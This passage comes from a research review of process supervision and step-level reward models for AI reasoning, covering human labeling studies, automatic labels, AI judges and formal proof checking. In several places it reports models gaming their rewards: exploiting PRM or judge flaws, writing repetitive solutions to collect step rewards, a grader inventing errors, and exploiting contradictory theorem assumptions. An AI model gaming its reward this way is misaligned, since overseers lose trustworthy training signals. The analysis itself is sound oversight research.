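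Requiring approval also reduces performance somewhat, because a system trained with MONA will miss good actions that the overseer doesn't understand. Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players at the time, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained with MONA would have learned to play it. They thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend MONA for them.

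### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's 2020 experiment on film reviews had people judge single steps with little context. The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The more divided versions of these arguments, which Ought calls depth 2, had 207 steps in all. Judges made 1,552 estimates of how likely a step's claim was to be true, an average of 7.5 per step.

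To turn the estimates into verdicts, Ought ranked the estimates for each step from lowest to highest and picked one position in the ranking, such as the middle. The step passed if the estimate at that position was above a chosen threshold, and the argument passed if every step did. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

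| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the settings in the first row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. With these settings, a single judge who gave one step a very low estimate could usually cause the whole argument to be rejected. The method accepted only 11 claims, of which 10 were true. With so few claims, the 95 percent confidence interval for the precision runs from about 59 percent to nearly 100 percent, and this doesn't account for choosing the settings after seeing the data. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

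The lone skeptic mattered because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, even when the claim was false. Nearly all the judges gave high estimates for some true claims, but no false claim got low estimates from nearly all of them.

Ought examined the method's mistakes under the second row's settings. It counted nine false claims that passed, although the published precision implies eight. In eight of the nine cases, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence, and in eight the individual steps were too complex, so most cases involved both problems. The person arguing against a claim could only offer quotations, which can't easily show that something is missing.

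The method also rejected 12 true claims. For six of them, the evidence was indirect. For example, one reviewer conveys a good opinion of a film through a long, sympathetic description of what its main character puts up with, but no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality. A judge who sees only two short quotations from the description can't tell that the reviewer liked the film.

The claims were meant to be clearly true or clearly false, but Ought later decided that three of the nine false claims were not necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the 12 true ones was ambiguous. So more than a third of the mistakes involved claims whose truth was open to dispute, even though anyone could read the whole review. Such disputes would presumably be more common with business strategy or public policy.

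The experiment suggests that people who see only fragments of an argument can sometimes tell a good one from a bad one, since they did no better than chance on bare claims. It doesn't show that their judgments are reliable. Ought calls the study exploratory and lists several other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims knowing the purpose of the experiment, and they looked for claims that suited depth-2 arguments. Some participants also judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded estimates from people who reported that this had influenced them.

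### Physicians and planted errors

Medical exam questions have an answer key, but a reasoning step can be unsafe as well as untrue. For each of 13,370 such questions, *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a sound chain of reasoning with one in which language models planted errors. In one example, step 5 of the flawed chain contains an invented blood test result, and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, but the final diagnosis is still correct. Other planted errors include ignoring the patient's circumstances, leaving out a safety check and considering too few possible diagnoses.

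Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the material. Physicians labeled 1,000 of the cases a second time to measure agreement. On 5,763 steps from flawed chains, they agreed 84.7 percent of the time about whether a step was wrong, with a kappa of 0.69, which is fairly high for medical judgments. But about a third of the steps in flawed chains were wrong, and all the errors came from a fixed list of 14 types. Physicians might agree less about mistakes that models make on their own, which can be harder to classify.

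A physician's correction entered the dataset only if at least two of three language models supported it. The team dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate cases because the corrections failed this test. Some of those corrections were no doubt mistakes, but in others a physician may have noticed something the models missed. The final labels therefore can't show how often experts notice things that language models don't.

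The team did test whether the physicians' review improved a PRM trained on the data. Without the review, the PRM caught 70.1 percent of wrong steps instead of 76.7 percent, and it raised at least one false alarm in 5.6 percent of sound chains instead of 2.1 percent. This suggests that the corrections contained useful information. However, the comparison somewhat favors the corrections because the test labels came from the same review process.

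The PRM caught 97.5 percent of altered numbers but only 68.8 percent of missing safety checks and 53.4 percent of missing prerequisites. These figures measure the model, not the physicians, but Ought's judges also had the most trouble with things that weren't in the text. The PRM caught 20 percentage points more of the safety errors when its training set included such errors than when it was trained on a set of the same size without them.

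Zheng and colleagues also tested whether step scores lead to better answers. Three language models each wrote 64 answers to every question in two sets of medical exam questions. Using the PRM's scores to weight a vote among the answers beat an unweighted vote in all six comparisons, by between 0.24 and 1.10 percentage points. Using the PRM to pick one answer did worse than an unweighted vote in five of the six. So although the PRM caught most of the planted errors, it was not good at choosing answers in this medical study. But in OpenAI's main test on competition mathematics, the PRM's pick beat an unweighted vote by almost nine points. The two studies used very different models, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

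Skill at judging mathematical steps did not carry over to medicine. The best mathematical process reward model tested caught only 31.7 percent of the wrong medical steps. Someone who wants step-level feedback in a new field will probably need labelers from that field and new rules about what counts as an error.

### What went wrong when an agent failed

An AI *agent* works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running programs, so its steps can be wasteful or premature as well as wrong. In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people examined 42 failed attempts by such agents and decided which of 17 kinds of error each contained. These included false inferences, repeating an action without making progress, and stopping while an essential part of the task was unresolved. The tasks had answers the researchers could check.

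The annotators agreed on 86.8 percent of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.47, because most kinds of error were absent from most attempts. The published figures imply that both annotators saw a given kind of error in about 57 of 714 decisions, and that only one did in about 94.

Even knowing the right answer, the team couldn't always tell whether an attempt had failed. Of the 60 recorded failures it first picked, it removed six because their answers were correct or equivalent to the correct one, and nine because it couldn't settle whether they had failed.

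In a separate test, three people sorted 60 steps by purpose: understanding the task, planning, reasoning, using a tool, checking a result or giving the final answer. On average, two people agreed on 63.2 percent of the steps, with a kappa of 0.47. This disagreement matters for step labels because whether a step is good depends partly on its purpose. An agent's statement that a supplier will probably deliver on time may be a reasonable assumption in a first plan but a serious mistake in a final check.

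Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked experts to find the step that made an attempt fail. They define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and they label the earliest one. An annotator therefore has to judge how the attempt would have gone if a step had been corrected. The team in the physics study described earlier labeled the earliest false step partly to avoid such judgments.

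The definition is hard to apply as written because it assumes that after the correction, the agents also carry out all the later steps correctly. Almost any early mistake would then count as decisive, even a harmless one. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistakes, and the researchers admit that seriousness can be subtle and even subjective.

Three experts on AI agents labeled 184 failed attempts by teams of language models. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per attempt. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, for example, the experts had to search the websites for it. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. They discussed these until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote, and then checked each other's remaining work. As with *Hard2Verify*, we can't tell from the final labels how often one expert working alone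 would have been right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could find the decisive step with and without the correct answer to the task. When it read attempts by automatically designed teams one step at a time, it was right 25.5 percent of the time with the answer and 15.3 percent without it. Random guessing would have been right 19.1 percent of the time. Their table contains exceptions to their claim that the answer helped in every case. On attempts by a team that people had designed, the same method scored 7.0 percent with the answer and 8.8 percent without it. Current models would no doubt do better, and these results are weak evidence of how much human experts rely on the answer.

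### Whether process supervision suits such tasks best

Ought recommends process supervision especially for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, whose results come too late or not at all. The lack of results is a good reason not to rely on outcome supervision, but it is no reason to expect that people can judge the steps well, and it makes it harder to find out whether they can. All the experiments described above had something to check against, whether a complete film review, an exam key or a second set of tests. Even with that help, some of the judges disagreed a good deal, and the medical PRM improved answers by about one percentage point at most.

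For a thirty-year forecast, though, the realistic alternative to judging the steps is someone's opinion of the whole forecast. Step judgments could be quite unreliable and still be better than that. Ought's experiment comes closest to testing this, and it found no clear difference between one-step and multi-step arguments. But its arguments were short enough for one person to take in, so it may have missed an advantage that appears only in much longer ones.

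A more direct test would use old decisions whose results the researchers know but the judges don't. Experts could rate each step of, say, two hundred business plans from ten years ago, and researchers could compare the ratings with what happened. Any one plan's results would depend partly on luck, but across all the plans, steps that experts approved should have turned out better than steps they rejected. If they hadn't, supervisors would have little reason to trust their own approval of new plans.

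Some open-ended tasks are much better suited to step-level judgment than others. One of Ought's examples is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer finds studies, checks whether each one addresses the question, had similar enough participants and was a randomized trial, and then combines the studies that pass. A trained reader can answer most of these questions by looking at a single paper, and another reader can check the answers. Combining the studies takes more judgment, but the reader knows what the evidence is. Experts have no comparable agreed procedure for choosing a company's strategy, so a supervisor who rates the steps has to decide what makes a step good as well as whether a given step meets that standard.

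## Step labels that do not come from people

Experts spent about 15 minutes on each step in *Hard2Verify*. At that rate, labeling a million training steps would take 250,000 hours, so developers have looked for ways to get step labels from programs or other models. If these labels are good enough, process supervision might not need reliable human judges at all. So far, each method still relies on human judgment, because someone has to write an answer key, check the AI that rates the steps, or read the statement that a formal proof establishes, though some of these jobs are much easier than rating steps.

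### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label a step by what happens when a model continues from it. A program gives the model the problem and the solution up to that step, and the model finishes the solution $N$ times. The step's label is the fraction of these continuations that reach the known answer:

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

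$a_j$ is the answer that continuation $j$ reaches, $a^*$ is the answer in the key, and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the *soft* label. A simpler *hard* label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches $a^*$ and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels.

Suppose pens cost $2 for three, and the problem asks for the price of 12. A solution begins, "12 pens make 4 groups of 3." From there, seven of eight continuations reach the right answer, $8, and one makes a multiplication error, so the soft label is 7/8 and the hard label is 1. The next step says, "Each group costs $3." Seven continuations now reach $12, and one corrects the price and reaches $8. The soft label falls to 1/8, which is sensible, but the hard label is still 1 because one continuation succeeded, and this trains the PRM to treat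 a false step as correct.

The formula measures the chance of success from a given point, which is related to correctness but not identical to it. In DeepMind's face-mask problem, a model that continues from "there are 2 days in a day" will probably multiply 6 by 2 and get the right answer, so that wrong line could get a perfect score. On hard problems, a sound step can be marked wrong. If the model can finish the problem from a sound first step only 5 percent of the time, all eight continuations fail in about 66 percent of cases, and the step gets a hard label of 0.

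Sampling more continuations makes one kind of hard-label error less common but the other more common. With 16 continuations instead of eight, the sound step gets a label of 0 only 44 percent of the time. But if the model reaches the right answer from a false step one time in ten, the chance that the false step gets a label of 1 rises from 57 to 81 percent. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they labeled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86 percent of the time with four continuations and less often with more, which they attribute to wrong steps being labeled correct. Soft labels do get closer to the true chance of success as $N$ grows, but that chance doesn't measure whether the step itself is correct.

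The labels also depend on which model finishes the solutions, though a step's correctness should not. In the same tests, larger models produced better labels, and a model that had not trained on the problems the 160 steps came from produced markedly worse ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives a less favorable assessment than Wang and colleagues, reporting that such labels correlate poorly with human ones regardless of how strong the model is or how many continuations it writes.

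*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) greatly reduced the computation the method needs with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. If some continuation from the midpoint reaches the answer, the algorithm treats the first half as sound and searches the second. If none does, it searches the first half. A 16-step solution then needs about four tests, or 32 continuations, instead of 128. The algorithm also reuses continuations as new solutions to search, and the two changes together produced 75 times as many labels for the same amount of computation. However, the search relies on no continuation recovering from an error. If one works around an error in the first half, the algorithm searches the second half instead.

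Luo and colleagues write that the whole process runs without human intervention, but one of the limitations they list is headed "Human supervision is still necessary", because the method needs problems with known answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point about continuation labels in general, which don't need people to annotate each step but still depend on the final target. So these labels avoid the judgment premise, that people can tell whether a step is correct. But they work only where outcome supervision also works, and they don't help with the forecasts and policy decisions that Ought had in mind.

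### What a model learns from these labels

Continuation labels have been useful for choosing among solutions when there is an answer key. In a test on 500 competition problems, a vote among 64 solutions solved 69.4 percent when weighted by a PRM trained on the OmegaPRM labels. It solved 67.6 percent when weighted by a PRM trained on *PRM800K*, OpenAI's human labels, and 67.2 percent with no weighting. Luo and colleagues present the result as a rise from 51 percent, the model's score with a single attempt, but unweighted voting accounts for most of that rise. Wang and colleagues also got better results with their labels than with *PRM800K*. They had four times as much data, and their labels covered solutions by models like the ones they tested, whereas *PRM800K* covers solutions by a version of GPT-4.

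Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether such PRMs can find errors in addition to picking answers. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each resulting PRM in two ways. In the first test, the PRM had to pick the best of eight solutions to each problem. In the second, it had to find the first error, if any, in solutions that experts had labeled for *ProcessBench*. The *ProcessBench* score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM correctly locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts an error-free one.

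| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | Right answers when picking from eight | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, data from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (*PRM800K*) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data, and its advantage came from the harder problems. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the new continuation labels did better, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2, but on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it scored 19.8 against 44.3. It passed only 54 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86 percent for the PRM trained on human labels. This would be expected if many sound steps on hard problems had been labeled incorrect because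 the model couldn't reach the right answer from them. The human labels, from *PRM800K*, cover different solutions, so the labeling method may not explain the whole difference. The continuation labels and the AI judge's labels can be compared more directly, because both cover the same 860,000 solutions.

When the PRMs pick from eight solutions, the order of the last three rows reverses, though the differences are small and a simple majority vote, at 66.2 percent, beats all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test counting only the final answer, so that a PRM is penalized for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' data located the error in such solutions only 3.8 percent of the time, against 38.2 percent for the one trained on human labels. Several published PRMs had also become close to outcome reward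 models, giving their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions.

A team that reports more right answers with automatic step labels has shown that the labels help pick answers, but it may have shown nothing about whether the PRM detects bad reasoning.

Automatic labels can still train a PRM to find errors well if they are filtered. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the labels from continuations and from the AI judge agreed on the first wrong step, about 40 percent of the data. A PRM trained on these solutions did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, well above the 56.5 of a PRM trained on human labels. So a good error finder in mathematics can be trained without human step labels, though researchers needed the human labels in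 *ProcessBench* to find out that it was good and that the unfiltered labels were bad.

One experiment suggests that outcome labels are enough to train a PRM to choose answers, but that training it to locate errors takes human step labels as well. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a PRM on a fifth of *PRM800K* together with many solutions labeled only by outcome. When they left out the human step labels, its accuracy at picking answers barely changed, from 74.4 to 74.2 percent, but its F1 at locating errors on *ProcessBench* fell from 65.8 to 56.2. When they left out the outcome labels instead, accuracy fell to 72.0 percent and F1 to 58.3.

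Their PRM also handles backtracking better than one that multiplies step scores. For each step, it estimates the chance that the step breaks a sound argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. Suppose the solution has a 10 percent chance of being sound after step 4, and step 5 repairs a broken argument with probability 0.8 and never breaks a sound one. The chance that the solution is now sound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent. Multiplying step scores would leave it at 10 percent or less. Labelers who stop at the first error never produce examples of repairs, so the model must learn about repairs largely from solutions that ended correctly.

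Other papers try to drop step labels altogether. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tries to learn step scores from outcome labels, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) aims to do without supervision. Both define the goal as finding the first wrong step, which is what OpenAI asked its labelers to do in 2023.

### AI judges and the experts who check them

An AI judge reads the reasoning and identifies where it goes wrong, much as a human labeler would. In principle it needs no answer key, so it could eventually be used on open-ended tasks. Some judges are still trained using answer keys, however. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on step labels based on verified final answers, so its training depends on the same keys as the continuation method.

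In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested how far one can trust such a judge on mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare. They did this because they needed to grade thousands of answers to 300 university-level exercises, mostly proofs. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each answer eight times with a reference solution. An answer counted as correct only if the judge found no substantive error in any of the eight reviews. A qualified mathematician then graded 600 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, a second graded 180 of those, and a third settled disagreements and doubtful cases. The mathematicians also had the reference solutions.

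The judge's verdict matched the experts' on 85.9 percent of answers. Experts rejected 8.7 percent of the answers the judge had accepted and accepted 18.1 percent of those it had rejected. The two experts agreed with each other 89.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, so the judge came fairly close to matching a second expert. When both experts rejected an answer, they named the same first error only 52.8 percent of the time, or 76.9 percent if neighboring steps count as a match. Physicists in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot had similar trouble agreeing on the first error.

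| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| None | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The table shows that rejecting an answer over a single objection throws out some sound answers. When only one of the eight reviews objected, the experts usually sided with the other seven. Allowing one objection would cut the share of rejected answers that experts consider sound from about 18 to 10 percent, but raise the share of accepted answers that they consider flawed from about 9 to 12 percent. The strict rule is probably better for a training reward, because a model can learn to exploit any flaws the judge misses.

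The 8.7 percent also depends on how often the model being judged is right. The table implies that the judge accepted about 79 percent of sound answers and 7 percent of flawed ones. Before the model under study was trained on textbook proofs, the judge accepted only 13.25 percent of its answers. If the same rates applied, about 8 percent of its answers were sound, and half of the accepted ones were flawed. A weak model's mistakes are probably easier to spot, so the real share of flawed answers among those accepted may well be lower. A developer who uses a well-tested judge on harder problems can't assume that the answers it accepts will be as trustworthy.

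All of these figures depend on the experts' verdicts being correct. If the judge and the mathematicians overlook the same gap in a proof, the study counts that as agreement. The method therefore still assumes that people can judge reliably, but only for 600 answers instead of every answer in a training set, so a team can check each one far more carefully. However, somebody has to repeat the comparison with experts when the subject, the judge or the model under study changes. In a field where experts disagree, there may be no standard good enough to test a judge against.

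An AI can also assist a human labeler without replacing one. A *critic* is a model that points out possible mistakes for a person to judge. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, critiqued code, and in the company's tests people preferred its critiques to human-written ones for most naturally occurring bugs. It also reported bugs that weren't there, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

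A labeler only has to recognize a mistake that a critic points out, which is easier than finding it. In the problem where Alice and Bob exchange colored balls, OpenAI's large PRM accepted a plausible step that missed half of the favorable cases, and many people would accept it too. If a critic wrote, "Bob now has two balls of the color Alice gave him," most of them could check the remark in a few seconds. But nothing prompts the labeler to look at a mistake the critic missed, and people may read less carefully when the critic reports no mistake, as they might when the final answer matches the reference answer.

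### Proofs that a program can check

When a proof assistant such as Lean checks the steps, nobody has to judge whether they follow. No other method comes as close to removing the assumption that humans can reliably judge steps. Formal checking also makes process and outcome supervision harder to distinguish. The checker accepts a finished proof only if every step is valid, so rewarding a finished proof also rewards valid steps. But it doesn't measure whether a valid step is useful. A model can write a hundred correct lines that bring it no closer to a proof, so a developer who wants to reward progress along the way needs another signal.

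People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. If the person or model translating it omits "positive", the statement becomes false, because setting all three numbers to 0 satisfies the equation. A checker would then accept a one-line refutation of a statement that looks like the theorem.

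That slip is easy to notice because the result is absurd. Software conventions can cause less obvious slips. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who formalizes "if $a - b = 0$, then $a = b$" for natural numbers has therefore written a false statement, even though it is true in ordinary mathematics.

The more worrying case is a proof that the checker accepts but that establishes nothing, because the statement's assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. The problem is obvious in "let $x$ be a natural number smaller than zero", but a research-level statement may have a dozen assumptions, two of which are incompatible in a way that only a specialist would notice. A model in training would get full reward for proving such a statement, and might find the contradiction before any person did.

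Even so, the human task is much smaller. A theorem's statement may take five lines when its proof takes five thousand, so the ease premise, which was doubtful for ordinary step labels, nearly always holds here. A reader can also test a statement, for example by asking for a proof that some object satisfies all the assumptions, which rules out a contradiction between them. But the reader still has to check the definitions the statement relies on. Mathematicians have used the definitions in well-established areas for years, but in new areas the model may have written them itself.

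Much work on mathematical proofs does not use formal checking. Fang and colleagues used MiniF2F and ProofNet, two collections of problems that other researchers had built for formal proof, but had models answer in ordinary language and an AI judge grade the answers.

### What developers have done with PRMs

The best-known decision against PRMs came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its report on R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, lists them among the approaches that had not worked. The company gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is hard to determine, since labels from models may be unsatisfactory and labels from people don't scale. And a model in training will learn to exploit a PRM, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished solutions, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale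 reinforcement learning. R1 learned mathematics mainly from checks of its final answers.

The second reason concerns the assumption that humans can reliably judge individual steps, which DeepSeek rejected as much for cost as for accuracy. The third reason would apply even if every label were right, because a PRM can fail on text unlike anything in its training data.

Comparisons from 2026 partly support this decision. Gan and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards and averaged its accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. It scored 59.2 percent before training and 63.0 after training on answer checks alone. Adding a PRM trained only on human step labels lowered the score to 59.0, erasing the gain. Adding the PRM that had learned from both steps and outcomes raised it to 65.4. In both cases the PRM gave rewards only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong,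 which provide no training signal when only answers are checked.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior GRPO, a method for code that rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct. This gives no feedback on the reasoning behind failed programs, but it prevents a model from earning the reward with steps that look good and lead to a program that doesn't work.

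Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a large advantage for step rewards on grade-school problems. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, and instead of a PRM they used a program that rewarded each step whose number matched a calculation in the human-written reference solution. The model solved 63.7 percent of the test problems with this reward, compared with 53.8 percent when it trained on final answers. The step reward largely included the outcome reward, since the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer. A program that matches numbers is also harder to exploit than a learned PRM, though it can reject a valid method that the reference solution doesn't use.

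Step rewards improved the model's answers but not its reasoning. On 45 problems, only 22 percent of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40 percent for the answer-rewarded model and 56 percent before any training. These results conflict with the abstract, where Palandye and colleagues say that step rewards led to more valid steps. The step-rewarded model wrote long solutions that repeated and contradicted themselves, presumably because it was rewarded for each matching number regardless of the surrounding text. Giving the final answer a 10 percent weight in the reward raised the well-formed share to 60 percent and lowered accuracy by less than three points. The percentages are rough with only 45 problems, but the gap between 22 and 60 percent is 17 solutions.

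Proofs can't be graded by checking a final answer, so DeepSeek went back to grading the reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, learned to write proofs using rewards from a second model, which listed the problems in each proof and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. This grader scores the proof as a whole, so nobody has to define a step, but it still has to judge the argument. DeepSeek trained the grader on proofs that mathematical experts had scored. Because the grader could be rewarded for a correct low score even if it invented the problems it listed, DeepSeek trained another model to check whether those problems were real. In the last rounds of training, labels from these models entirely replaced the experts' scores, after the team had checked that the two agreed well.
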